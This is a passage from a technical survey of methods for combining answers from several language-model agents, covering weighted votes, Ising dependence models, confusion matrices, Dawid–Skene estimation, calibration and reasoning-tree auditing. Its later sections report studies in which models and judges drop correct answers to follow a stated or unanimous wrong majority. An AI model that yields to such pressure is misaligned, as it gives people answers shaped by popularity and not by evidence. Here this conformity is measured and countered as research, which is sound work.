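If agents repeat one another's mistakes, each repeated vote should count for less. Suppose two agents with 65% accuracy choose A and one agent with 75% accuracy chooses B. If their errors are independent, A wins by 1.24 to 1.10 in log-odds and has a 53% probability of being right. If the first two agents are copies of each other, their votes count as one, so B wins by 1.10 to 0.62 and has a 62% probability of being right.

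Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate such relationships for yes-no questions. An *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets, represents how neighbouring particles tend to line up. Here the particles are votes. If Jⱼ is 1 when agent j votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a set of votes, given the right answer, is proportional to

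exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ).

hⱼ describes how readily agent j votes yes, and it depends on the right answer. A positive Wⱼₖ means agents j and k tend to vote yes together, and a negative one means they tend not to. If the W values are the same whether the right answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for shared errors. If the W values differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of agents voted together.

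The paper's own example is more extreme than the one above. Agent 1 votes no, and agents 2 and 3 vote yes. A calculation that uses each agent's individual error rates but assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes. The true probability is 4%. When the right answer is yes, agents 2 and 3 vote yes 38% and 25% of the time, so if they were independent, both would vote yes about 10% of the time. They actually do so only 0.03% of the time, so seeing both vote yes is strong evidence that the answer is no. The case is contrived, since agents 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right, but it shows that correct individual error rates aren't enough.

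The method learns all its values from unlabelled answers. With six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

| Task | Plain vote | Weights assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains of 8 to 10 points over voting are large, especially beside Kohli's nine-model study, where better aggregation closed at most about a fifth of the shortfall. But the published comparison omits the best single model, which might have done as well. The method also needed 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. It has to estimate 42 values with six agents, and would have to estimate 182 with 13. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking whether the fitted model changes with different random starting values, and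 whether its probabilities are accurate on a small labelled set. If either check fails, the apparent relationships between agents may be noise.

Berti-Equille's method is simpler and works with any number of options. Each agent gets a discount equal to one divided by the number of agents on the same base model, so the six Llama agents get a sixth of a vote each. If the base models are unknown, the method groups agents that agree unusually often. To find the most likely answers, it multiplies each agent's log-odds weight by the discount and adds up the results. It then re-estimates each agent's accuracy from those answers and repeats both steps. Berti-Equille named the method after *belief propagation*, which also passes estimates back and forth, but the calculation is mean-field variational inference.

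The discount accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. All agents have the same weight in the first pass, so that pass is a vote with discounts, and it scored 71.7% on MMLU, compared with 71.6% for the full procedure. The later passes are still useful for judging the agents, because the estimated accuracies ranked the 13 agents almost correctly, while the three standard methods ranked them largely backwards.

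The study also re-tested the two methods from Ai and colleagues, using its own implementation:

| | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 63.9% | 96.9% | 52.6% | 85.3% |
| Log-odds weights based on it | 58.7% | 96.9% | 55.3% | 85.2% |
| Each model family discounted to one vote | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
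| Best single agent, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

Neither of the re-tested methods clearly beat the plain vote on any of the four benchmarks, and both clearly lost to it on TruthfulQA. The make-up of the panels probably explains much of the difference from the original results. Ai and colleagues mostly used one model from each of four families. When they used two models from each family, their methods still beat the vote by 0.4 to 2.2 points, but they never tried a panel with six agents running on one weak model.

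Discounting by family can also lower accuracy when the largest family is the most accurate. Berti-Equille tested thousands of smaller panels drawn from the same agents. On MMLU, discounting beat the plain vote in 98% of the randomly drawn panels whose largest family wasn't the most accurate, by a median of 10 points, but lost in 84% of those whose largest family was, by a median of 3 points. In another test, adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the plain vote's accuracy from 61% to 81%, while the discounted vote stayed at about 71% because it counted the copies together as one vote.

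A team without labels can't easily tell which case it is in. Berti-Equille tested two possible warning signs, which were how often the largest family agreed with the other agents and how often discounting changed the result. Across all panels combined, neither was much better than chance at predicting whether discounting would help.

A few labelled questions solve the problem, partly by identifying the best agent so that no vote is needed. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions gave 80.5% on MMLU, higher than any method of combining the agents. Five labelled questions were enough to beat family discounting on that benchmark. The best agent was easy to identify because the agents differed widely in accuracy. Twenty questions would be far too few to tell an agent with 90% accuracy from one with 87%, but with agents that similar, voting would also lose less accuracy compared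 with using the best one.

### Confidence on the question at hand

An accuracy weight is the same for every question, whereas an agent's confidence may vary with how likely it is to be right on each one. A system could therefore weight each vote by the agent's confidence, but raw confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the *EMS* comparison, weighting nine models' votes by their reported confidence lowered accuracy from 86.38% to 85.79%, while weighting them by past performance raised it to 86.61%.

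Confidence is more useful after *calibration*, which uses labelled questions to adjust the confidence scores so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) applies calibration to pairs of agents that debate for one round. An agent switches to its post-debate answer only if the debate raised its confidence by more than a threshold. The system then combines the two agents' confidence as log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)) for confidence c, adding them if the agents agree. If they disagree, it takes the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger.

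Two agents that agree with confidences of 80% and 70% would have a combined confidence of 90% if their evidence were independent. But the agents have read each other's arguments, so some of that evidence counts twice. Elahi and colleagues multiply the total log-odds by a discount that they fit on labelled questions. Its median was 0.65, which lowers the 90% to 81%. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, so nearly every pair was overconfident without it. Because the discount scales the whole total, it makes the reported confidence more accurate without changing which answer wins.

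The confidence-based methods had a modest effect on correctness. Across five benchmarks, their average score ranged from 0.9 points below the better single agent to 3.8 points above it. The study doesn't show a gain over voting, because a plain vote between two agents can't settle a disagreement. The methods were much better at ranking answers from most to least trustworthy, which is useful when a system can send doubtful questions to a person. If the share of right answers among those reported at, say, 90% confidence drops, the calibration no longer holds. This can happen when the questions change. Shared misconceptions may stay hidden until someone checks the answers, since a model can be very confident of a popular mistake.

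### Agents that complement one another

A team can choose agents that make different mistakes, instead of discounting related agents after they have answered. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) chooses from 40 candidate agents, made from eight models with five prompts each. Five of them answer each question, and another model, the *summariser*, reads their responses and writes the final answer. The summariser need not follow the majority, so this is closer to using a judge than to voting.

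Their most accurate selection method starts with no agents. It tries adding each model in turn, measures how often the summariser is right on labelled questions, and keeps the model that improves accuracy most, along with that model's best prompt. It repeats this until it has five agents. An agent that is mediocre alone can be chosen if it improves the team. The method used 400 labelled questions and about 16,000 calls to the summariser. Another version avoids these calls by training a small classifier to predict the right option from the agents' answers. It then chooses the agents whose answers are the best predictors.

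| How the five agents were chosen | Competition maths | Causal reasoning | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five most accurate | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| By their effect on the summariser | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| By how well their answers predict the right one | 61.1% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| No selection: all 40 | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |

On competition maths, choosing complementary agents was 28 points better than choosing the most accurate ones. But using all 40 agents did just as well, so careful selection mainly avoided running the other 35. On MMLU-Pro, picking the five most accurate agents was slightly better than the expensive method. Zhang and colleagues turned the open maths questions into five-option ones by adding random whole numbers, which would rarely match a common mistake. The test therefore provides little evidence about panels that share a tempting wrong answer.

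By comparison, a panel of five prompts for the most accurate model scored 34.9% on the maths questions. Those five agents tended to be all right or all wrong together, so the summariser seldom received a correct minority answer. A team can check for this in its own logs by counting how many of its agents were right on each labelled question. If most of the counts are zero or five, no weighting will help much, and the team should replace some of the agents. It should repeat the check after changing the summariser, because the best set of agents for one summariser may not be the best for another.

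## Weighting agents by what each does well

An accuracy weight gives an agent the same influence whatever it answers and whatever the question is about. But an agent's competence can vary by answer class. A model that screens payments, for example, may miss a lot of fraud but almost never raise a false alarm, so its "fraud" answers deserve much more weight than its "not fraud" answers. Competence can also vary by question type. A model may be good at cardiology questions and poor at psychiatry questions, whichever option it picks. To measure competence by answer class, a team has to find how often each agent gives each answer when a particular class is correct. For competence by question type, it has to sort the questions by subject and find each agent's accuracy in each group.

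Measuring an agent's competence by answer class makes sense only if an answer means the same thing in every question, as "fraud" does. This rules out the answers 3 and 4 in the circle puzzle, as well as the lettered options in an exam. Option B is a different claim in each exam question, so an agent's record when it answers B mostly reflects habits such as favouring a certain letter.

### When one "yes" outweighs two "no"s

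A *confusion matrix* has a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. The entry Cⱼ(k, a) is the share of questions with true class k on which agent j answers a. The *base rate* πₖ is the share of all questions whose true class is k. If the agents' errors are independent once the true class is fixed, Bayes' rule gives each class the score

score(k) = πₖ × Πⱼ Cⱼ(k, aⱼ),

where aⱼ is the answer agent j gave. The system reports the class with the highest score. Dividing each score by their total gives the probability of each class.

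Suppose there are two classes, P and N, and three agents:

| | Says P when P is true | Says P when N is true |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60% | 2% |
| Agents 2 and 3, each | 60% | 20% |

Agent 1 says P and the other two say N. If both classes are equally common, the base rates cancel, and P scores 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 while N scores 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128. P is therefore 7.5 times as likely as N, which gives it a probability of 88%.

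Agent 1 answers P and agents 2 and 3 answer N, so the majority vote reports N. Log-odds weighting also reports N, because agent 1 is right 79% of the time overall and has a weight of 1.32, while the other two are each right 70% of the time and have a combined weight of 1.69. But overall accuracy doesn't show that agent 1's P is much stronger evidence than its N. Agent 1 says P 30 times as often when P is true as when N is true. Agents 2 and 3 are each only twice as likely to say N when N is true as when P is true, so together their answers favor N by a factor of 4. The three answers combined therefore favor P by a factor of 30/4, or 7.5.

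Across all the answers these agents might give, the vote is right 80.1% of the time and the confusion-matrix rule is right 84.2% of the time. The whole gain comes from cases where only agent 1 answers P.

The result depends on the base rate. If only 10% of questions are P, the scores become 0.0096 for P and 0.0115 for N, and N wins again. The two classes tie when P makes up about 12% of questions.

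At a base rate of 10%, P still has a 45% chance of being right in this example, and reporting N may be a bad choice. The rule maximises the number of right answers, so it treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad. At this base rate, it is more accurate overall than the majority vote (94.4% against 92.3%) but catches fewer of the true P cases (50% against 65%). A team that considers a miss worse than a false alarm can multiply P's score by how many times worse it is. In this example, the rule would then report P if a miss were about 1.2 times as harmful.

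### Filling in the matrices

With labelled questions, the procedure is short:

1. Label a validation set that contains enough examples of every class.
2. Count how often each agent gave each answer for each true class, and smooth the counts.
3. Set the base rates from a random sample of the questions the system now receives.
4. Fix all these numbers and compare the rule with the vote on held-out questions, using the paired test.

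The validation set can contain extra examples of a rare class, because each row of the matrix describes only questions with the same true class. But the base rates can't be estimated from such a set, because the extra examples overrepresent the rare class.

Smoothing means adding a small number to each count before dividing. Without it, an agent that never said P on 50 questions whose correct answer was N would get an entry of zero, and a single P from that agent would rule out N even if twenty other agents said N. Adding one to each count makes the entry 1/52, or about 2%.

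When a class is rare, the amount added to the counts can matter more than the data. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) added 2 to the count of right answers and 0.5 to the count of each wrong one. With three classes, an agent that was right on two of five examples would get an entry of 4/8, or 50%. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled video and sound, added 50 to the count of right answers for its own expert annotators, which would raise the entry in the same example to 95%. Adding that much may be reasonable for trusted human experts, but for a language model it would replace the evidence with a guess about the model's accuracy.

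Small entries are the hardest to estimate and often the most important. If agent 1 gave one false alarm on 50 true N questions, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. At equal base rates this hardly matters, because P wins in the example until the rate reaches 15%. But if 20% of questions are P, P wins only while the rate is below 3.75%, and 50 labelled examples are too few to show whether it is.

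Labelling only split votes saves money when a team measures a rule's gains, but it is a poor way to estimate the matrices. An agent behaves differently on disputed questions than on all questions. Selecting questions where the agents disagreed also makes their answers dependent on one another, even if they were independent before the selection. The matrices and base rates should both describe the full range of questions.

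### Estimating the matrices without labels

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate all of this from the answers alone in 1979, for human observers. It works as follows:

1. Guess how likely each class is for every question, usually from the share of agents that chose it.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were labels. Calculate the base rates from them, and fill in each agent's confusion matrix. A question that is 70% likely to be P counts as 0.7 of a P question and 0.3 of an N question.
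3. Use the new matrices and base rates in the scoring rule to recalculate the probabilities for every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The first pass repeats the vote's mistakes. In the three-agent example with equal base rates, using the majority answers as labels puts agent 1's false-alarm rate at 8% instead of 2%, because a correct P from agent 1 alone counts as a false alarm. Agents 2 and 3 seem to detect 79% of P cases instead of 60%, because they often form the majority themselves. These estimates give a lone P from agent 1 only a one-in-four chance of being right. Later passes can move away from the vote, but they start from estimates biased against dissenters.

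With three independent agents and two classes, the agents' answers provide just enough information to recover the true rates. There are seven unknowns (one base rate and two rates per agent), and the eight possible answer patterns have seven independent frequencies. With two agents there are five unknowns and only three independent frequencies, so the method needs labels or strong assumptions.

Al Mujahid and colleagues used only two models to sort 35,278 code comments mentioning AI assistance, and the models disagreed about the type of task in 11,781 of them. They used 400 human-labelled comments to set the initial matrices. On 100 others, the combined labels agreed reasonably well with the human ones, scoring 0.70 for the type of task on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the combined labels look doubtful for the rarer classes. Human annotators put about 5% of a random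 sample into "code enhancement", while the combined labels put 16% of the full collection there. The human sample contained only 20 examples of that class, so the method had little data on it.

A simpler version gives each agent one reliability score instead of a matrix, assumes that the agent's errors are spread evenly over the other answers the panel gave, and then applies log-odds weights. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* on nine small models and 1,560 questions. With one answer per model, it scored 72.3%, compared with 63.0% for the vote and 73.0% for weights fitted to labelled questions. With eight samples per model, it scored 76.9% and the label-fitted weights scored 76.2%. The best single model scored 75.0%.

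The method was especially good at recovering correct answers that had been outvoted. On questions where at least one model was right but the right answer tied or trailed in the vote, accuracy rose from 6.2% under the vote to 55.5%. On questions where the right answer led the vote, accuracy fell from 100% to 95.7%. Over the whole test, the method gained about 16 points from the first group and lost about 3 from the second, although some of the gain came from the repeated sampling.

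Berti-Equille had found the opposite for the full Dawid–Skene method, which sided with six related Llama agents and scored 50%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Rozza and colleagues chose models that varied in size, specialism and family. Their models still shared errors, which made the method very overconfident. It gave its answers an average probability of 99% but was right 77% of the time. A team could use the method's answers but would need to recalibrate its probabilities before trusting them.

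*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends such methods when models agree little or when one seems to have a systematic bias. It recommends full matrices when errors are lopsided and another method, GLAD, when some questions are much harder than others. GLAD gives each agent one ability score and each question one difficulty score, so it can't represent an agent whose "yes" is more reliable than its "no".

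### Three models and 8,837 disputed accounting judgements

Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, studied a panel with that kind of bias. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a paragraph from a company's accounts met a particular requirement of the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The possible answers were "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable". All three models agreed on 11,161 of 20,000 paragraph-requirement pairs. Human analysts settled 8,837 of the rest, nearly all of which were two-to-one splits.

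The table shows the share of each class that the models and their majority vote got right on these disputed pairs:

| | Complied (10% of pairs) | Not complied (16%) | Not applicable (74%) | All pairs | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 98% | 2% | 18.3% | 0.095 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 27% | 82% | 67.2% | 0.687 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 13% | 90% | 73.7% | 0.713 |
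| Majority vote | 28% | 50% | 72% | 64.1% | 0.671 |

The F1 score of a class combines the share of its true cases that a method finds with the share of the cases the method reports that are right. Weighted F1 is the average of these scores, with each class weighted by its size. It measures performance better here than accuracy does, because a program that always answered "not applicable" would be right on 73.9% of the pairs, more often than any of the models, but would have a weighted F1 of only 0.63.

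GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of the disputed pairs, so its vote carried almost no information but still counted as one of three. If either of the other models also answered "not complied", that answer usually won. The majority vote was right only 23% of the time when it came out as "not complied", which made it less accurate overall than either Claude or Gemini.

At least one model was right on 95.2% of the disputed pairs. The vote was right on 64.1%, so the outvoted model had the right answer on about 31%. A selector that always picked a correct model when there was one would have a weighted F1 of 0.949.

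None of the eleven methods that combined the models without human labels came close to that. MACE, which gives each model a single reliability score, did best at 0.722, barely above Gemini alone. CROWDLAB had the highest accuracy of the eleven, at 79.1%, but its F1 on "not complied" was 0.00.

Dawid–Skene scored 0.671, the same as the vote. Akasukpe and colleagues attribute this to the size of the panel, arguing that three models don't provide enough information to estimate three full matrices. That is probably not the whole explanation, because three models and three classes involve 20 unknowns, and the 27 possible answer patterns have 26 independent frequencies to estimate them from.

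Starting from the vote may have done more damage. The study also reports each model's matrix with the vote as the answer key, where Claude answers "not complied" on only 0.5% of the "not applicable" pairs. The figure is so low because GPT-4.1 answers "not complied" so often. When Claude makes the same mistake, the two form a majority and the mistake counts as correct. If those two models answer "not complied" and Gemini answers "not applicable", these matrices give odds of about 59 to 1 that the majority is right. The estimates confirm the vote that produced them, so repeating the steps changes nothing.

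The researchers then trained a classifier on the human labels using *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Of the classifier's 1,565 inputs, 29 summarise the models' answers and probabilities, and the other 1,536 represent the text of the requirement and the paragraph. It scored 0.817 and was right on 82.4% of the disputed pairs, which closes 42% of the gap between MACE and the perfect selector.

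Most of the gain came from reading the text. Four kinds of classifier all scored about 0.727 using only the 29 inputs about the models. Adding the text raised this to 0.808, and tuning added the rest. Those 29 inputs include everything a confusion-matrix vote would use, and more, so better class-specific weights would probably have improved little on Gemini alone. The system can ignore GPT-4.1 because it is known to be biased, but Claude and Gemini still disagree on many pairs.

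Akasukpe and colleagues conclude that which model to trust depends on the content. The classifier may also be answering some questions itself, since it can output a class that no model chose. A small language model that they trained on the human labels, apparently with only the text as input, scored 0.755, higher than every label-free method of combining the three large models.

The exact score may be unreliable. The researchers tuned the classifier on the same data splits they used to score it, and a later run gave 0.813. Each company paragraph appeared in up to five pairs, so a test paragraph could also have appeared in the training data, paired with another requirement. On the pairs where the three models agreed, the classifier matched their answer only 66% of the time. Nobody has checked those pairs by hand, but a team should probably use such a classifier only on disputes like those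 it was trained on.

The human labels are uncertain. Three junior analysts each labelled a separate share of the pairs, so most labels are one person's opinion. All three labelled 161 of the pairs, and two senior specialists reviewed those on which they disagreed. On these 161 pairs, any two analysts agreed 65.8% of the time on average, and the chance-corrected agreement was a modest 0.39. These pairs were harder than average because they included nearly all the three-way splits between the models. Even so, the classifier matched the labels more often than the analysts matched one another, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

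The study also found that adding human labels to a label-free method can make it less accurate. The researchers gave a different estimation procedure, one that adjusts the models' confidence, between 100 and 5,000 of the human labels. Up to 1,000 labels made no difference, and 5,000 lowered weighted F1 from 0.672 to 0.513. All the labels came from disputed pairs, so the procedure learned how the models behave on their hardest cases and applied that to all cases.

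### Weights by type of question

For exam questions and other tasks without fixed classes, a team can record accuracy by subject. Bao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise-aware Multi-LLM Recruitment and Collaboration for Medical Decision-Making*, built such a record for 13 open models from 1,272 medical questions. A large model sorted the questions into nine hospital departments and three levels of difficulty. Each model's score for a new question is then

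0.7 × accuracy in that department + 0.3 × accuracy at that level of difficulty.

Keeping department and difficulty separate leaves an average of about 140 questions per department. A table with a cell for every combination of the two would have fewer than 50 questions per cell, too few to tell most models apart.

The scores decide who takes part. The four highest-scoring models answer, the best of them criticises the answers, all four answer again, and another model writes the final response with the scores in view. To test the table, Bao and colleagues kept this process and changed only how they chose the models:

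| How the models were chosen | Health questions from MMLU-Pro (818) | Israeli specialist exam (655) |
|---|---|---|
| Four at random | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| The four most accurate overall | 69.4% | 67.9% |
| The three most accurate overall | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| The four best for the question's type | 74.5% | 71.9% |

Choosing by type beat the better of the two overall rankings by 4.0 points on each test, which amounts to 33 questions on one and 26 on the other. This is decent evidence that the models' strengths differ by subject, and that a table from one exam is useful on another. It doesn't show that the scores would work as vote weights. In the paper's example, about a woman with chronic widespread pain, the models with scores of 79 and 73 first chose the wrong drug, and those with scores of 75 and 70 chose the right one. Weighting the votes by these scores would have selected the wrong drug,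 and the right one won only after the round of criticism.

*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of competence in a weighted vote. Its panels of agents made yes-no judgements, such as whether an answer is truthful. The method estimates how often each agent is correct when the right answer is yes, and how often when it is no. In one version, these skills vary with the question. A small language model estimates the answer from the question and is trained to predict the agents' answers, so training needs no labels, though the researchers used 250 labelled examples to choose settings.

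| Accuracy with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Invented facts in dialogue | Truthfulness | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 76.8% | 67.8% | 64.7% |
| SkillAggregation, fixed skills | 80.8% | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| SkillAggregation, skills vary by question | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% |
| Best single agent | 76.6% | 69.8% | 64.7% |

Letting the skills vary by question added at most 0.3 points. The large gain on the first task seems to come mostly from the small model processing the text itself, because training it only to imitate the majority vote gave 78.8%. With larger agents (about 70 billion parameters), the method beat the majority vote by 4.0, 0.9 and 0.1 points. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it did not reliably beat the vote.

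In the preference task, class-specific skills helped correct a position bias. Some of the weaker agents tended to choose whichever response came first, so their "first is better" answers were weak evidence. Dawid–Skene can detect this bias and give those answers less weight, which raised accuracy from 63.9% to 64.7%. But showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results raised the plain vote's accuracy to 66.3%. If the team knows the cause of a bias, removing it may work better than reweighting the answers, though here it doubled the number of calls.

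A system can also use a model's record of competence to decide how much collaboration a question needs. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a fixed test of 48 questions, 12 in each of four areas, ordered from easy to hard. From the results and the text of a new question, the system estimates how well the model will perform, then decides how many roles the model should play and which roles should communicate. All the roles run on one model, so the method doesn't weight votes from different models. Without the test results, the system used about two and a half times as many tokens and scored 3 points lower on average over three benchmarks. Each model's score on MMLU, one of the benchmarks, is based on only 153 questions, so a 3-point difference there is four or five questions.

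Agents may also specialise because of their prompts. Kirtac (2026), in *Learning to Aggregate Zero-Shot LLM Agents for Corporate Disclosure Classification*, had three agents read 18,420 company announcements, one for current results, one for the company's outlook and one for risks. A simple statistical model then learned to predict whether the share price would rise the next day, using only the agents' labels, confidence and pattern of agreement. Kirtac trained the model on earlier announcements and tested it on later ones, which is how a real system would have to work.

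Averaged over rises and falls, the learned model was right 61.2% of the time and the vote 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The learned model beat the vote by 0.9 points when the agents agreed and by 4.5 points when they split two to one. So a learned rule can improve somewhat on the vote using only the pattern of answers. But the target is a market movement, which depends on much more than the announcement, and the language models' training data may include news from part of the test period. The result is only weak evidence about choosing a correct factual answer.

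Weighting can also make little difference. *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026) reports that a weighted vote did about as well as a plain one on 200 labelled samples. Classifying in stages, with the weights tied to confidence, did better.

### When the questions or the models change

A change in base rates is the easiest problem to fix, provided the agents still behave the same way within each class. In the three-agent example, agent 1 answers P on 60% of P questions and 2% of N questions. If it starts answering P on 13.6% of all questions, the base rate of P must be (0.136 − 0.02)/(0.6 − 0.02), or 20%. The team can use that figure in the scoring rule without new labels. At a 20% base rate, P has a 65% probability of being correct when only agent 1 answers P, so the rule again chooses P.

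But a new version of agent 1 that raised more false alarms would produce the same signal. If fraud still made up 10% of cases and the false-alarm rate had risen from 2% to 8.4%, agent 1 would also say P on 13.6% of questions. The team would then trust its P answers more, even though they had become less reliable. A jump in one agent's share of P answers but not in the others' suggests that the agent has changed. Labelling a few dozen of its recent P answers would help to tell the two cases apart.

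After any change of model or prompt, the team should run the agent on a stored set of labelled questions and fill in its matrix again. Learned aggregators need updating too. Akasukpe and colleagues say that theirs must be refitted when the panel changes, although the part that represents the text can stay. A table of expertise by subject also goes out of date when models change, and a team that replaces its models every few months may never collect enough labels for the rare subjects. Such a team can shrink each agent's estimated accuracy in a subject towards its overall accuracy, and give more weight to its results in that subject as labels accumulate.

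Open-ended answers have no classes from which to build a matrix. Rozza and colleagues instead treat the different answers that the panel gave to a question as its options, which lets them include maths problems with numerical answers. The method can then estimate how reliable an agent is in general, but not how reliable it is when it gives a particular kind of answer. For essays or plans, a team would first have to decide which responses count as the same answer.

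Balasubramanian and colleagues showed that a rule that assumes agents err independently can give wrong results when they share errors, even if it uses the correct error rates for every agent. In the three-agent example with P at 10% of questions, adding an exact copy of agent 1 would raise the calculated probability of P from 45% to 96%, although the copy adds no evidence.

A team with a small panel and plenty of labels can avoid assuming independence by skipping the separate matrices. Three agents and three classes can produce only 27 patterns of answers, so the team can look up each pattern in its labelled data and report the class that was right most often. This accounts for shared errors, but the number of patterns grows quickly. Five agents and four classes give 1,024, most of them too rare to estimate. The method also can't distinguish between two questions on which the agents gave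 the same answers for different reasons.

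## Examining the reasoning before overturning a majority

Weights and confusion matrices use only the agents' answers and past records, so they can't distinguish a sound argument from a careless one. In the circle puzzle, the two agents that answer 4 follow the centre of the small circle, while the three that answer 3 only compare circumferences. A system that reads both arguments could report 4, even if all five agents have the same record.

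*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) gives an extreme case from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong output, eight gave another wrong output, and one was right. Judges that read the full reasoning selected the correct one. Over the whole test, the judges solved seven more puzzles than voting did, and in all seven the correct answer was in the minority. The format helped, because ARC-AGI-2 accepts two guesses per puzzle, so a judge can submit both a popular answer and a rare one, which a system limited to one answer cannot do.

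### Whether judges follow the vote count

A judge that sees all the candidates can count them, and it may side with the larger group without weighing the arguments. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested for this by asking judges to compare a better and a worse response. They then repeated the question with an added sentence claiming that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse one. Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, so the researchers also sent each original prompt twice and calculated

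excess = share of verdicts that changed with the added sentence − share that changed on plain repetition.

A judge counted as biased if the 95% interval for its excess lay entirely above 5 points. None of the five language models from 2026 was biased by this measure. The study also covered eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost far less to run. Five of these were biased. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. A team that switches to a cheaper decision model as its judge may therefore bring back a bias that was mostly absent from the underlying model.

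The test used a bare claim about what people prefer. A real panel supplies several written arguments for the same wrong answer, which could be more persuasive.

An agent's model size also seems to affect how readily it conforms. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often a model adopted a wrong answer given by most or all of its seven peers. When no peer gave the right answer, models of up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time, and models of at least 27 billion did so 7.1% of the time. Two dissenting peers lowered these rates only to 25.2% and 4.3%. The small models stopped conforming only when the wrong answer was close to losing its majority.

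*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that a unanimous wrong group made 23 open-weight models abandon a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact. But most ways of making a model resist a wrong group also made it less likely to accept a correction from a group that was right.

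### How AgentAuditor compares arguments

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose a system called AgentAuditor that looks only at the points where the agents' reasoning separates. It works as follows:

1. Cut each candidate's reasoning into steps, each making one claim or doing one operation.
2. Build a tree from the steps. Starting at the root, compare each step's embedding with those of the steps that already follow the current point. If the closest is similar enough (above a threshold τ), merge the two. Otherwise, start a new branch.
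3. Find the forks, where a point has two or more branches. For each fork, collect the shared steps that lead to it, the next few steps on each branch, and the number of agents on each branch.
4. Ask a language model, the *auditor*, which branch has the better facts, logic and fit with the question. It returns a choice, a confidence score and a short reason.
5. If the confidence is high enough, follow the chosen branch and drop the others. If not, keep several branches to the end and have the auditor compare the complete candidates.

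In the circle puzzle, all five agents might begin by writing the radii as r and 3r. Their next steps would split into two branches, one following the path of the centre and the other dividing the circumferences. The auditor then compares two arguments instead of five, because the three copies of the mistake have merged.

In a GSM8K example from the paper, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the answer is 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. One agent added the two kinds of slice together before converting them to pizzas. Another multiplied by seven instead of six because it counted the host, Kate. The auditor rejected each mistake at the fork where it appeared.

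The tree can contain errors before the auditor examines it. Many embedding models assign similar vectors to the steps "6 × 6 = 36" and "7 × 6 = 42", and if the system merges them, the tree no longer shows where the agents disagreed. A stricter similarity threshold avoids this but splits one argument into several branches whenever agents word it differently.

Errors also build up along the path. If an auditor is right 90% of the time at each fork and its errors are independent, it gets three forks in a row right only 73% of the time (0.9³). The system therefore keeps several branches when the auditor is unsure. Removing that step lowered accuracy in every comparison.

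The auditor's prompt includes an instruction to disregard popularity, so it is odd that the prompt also lists how many agents support each branch. A builder could leave the counts out.

### Training on cases where the majority was wrong

Yang and colleagues leave the counts in and train the auditor not to rely on them. They take questions on which the majority was wrong and at least one agent was right, and find the first fork between the two sides. Each such fork gives a training pair, in which the preferred response y⁺ chooses the branch that leads to the right answer and the rejected response y⁻ chooses the majority's branch. The method, *Anti-Consensus Preference Optimization*, minimises

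L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)))].

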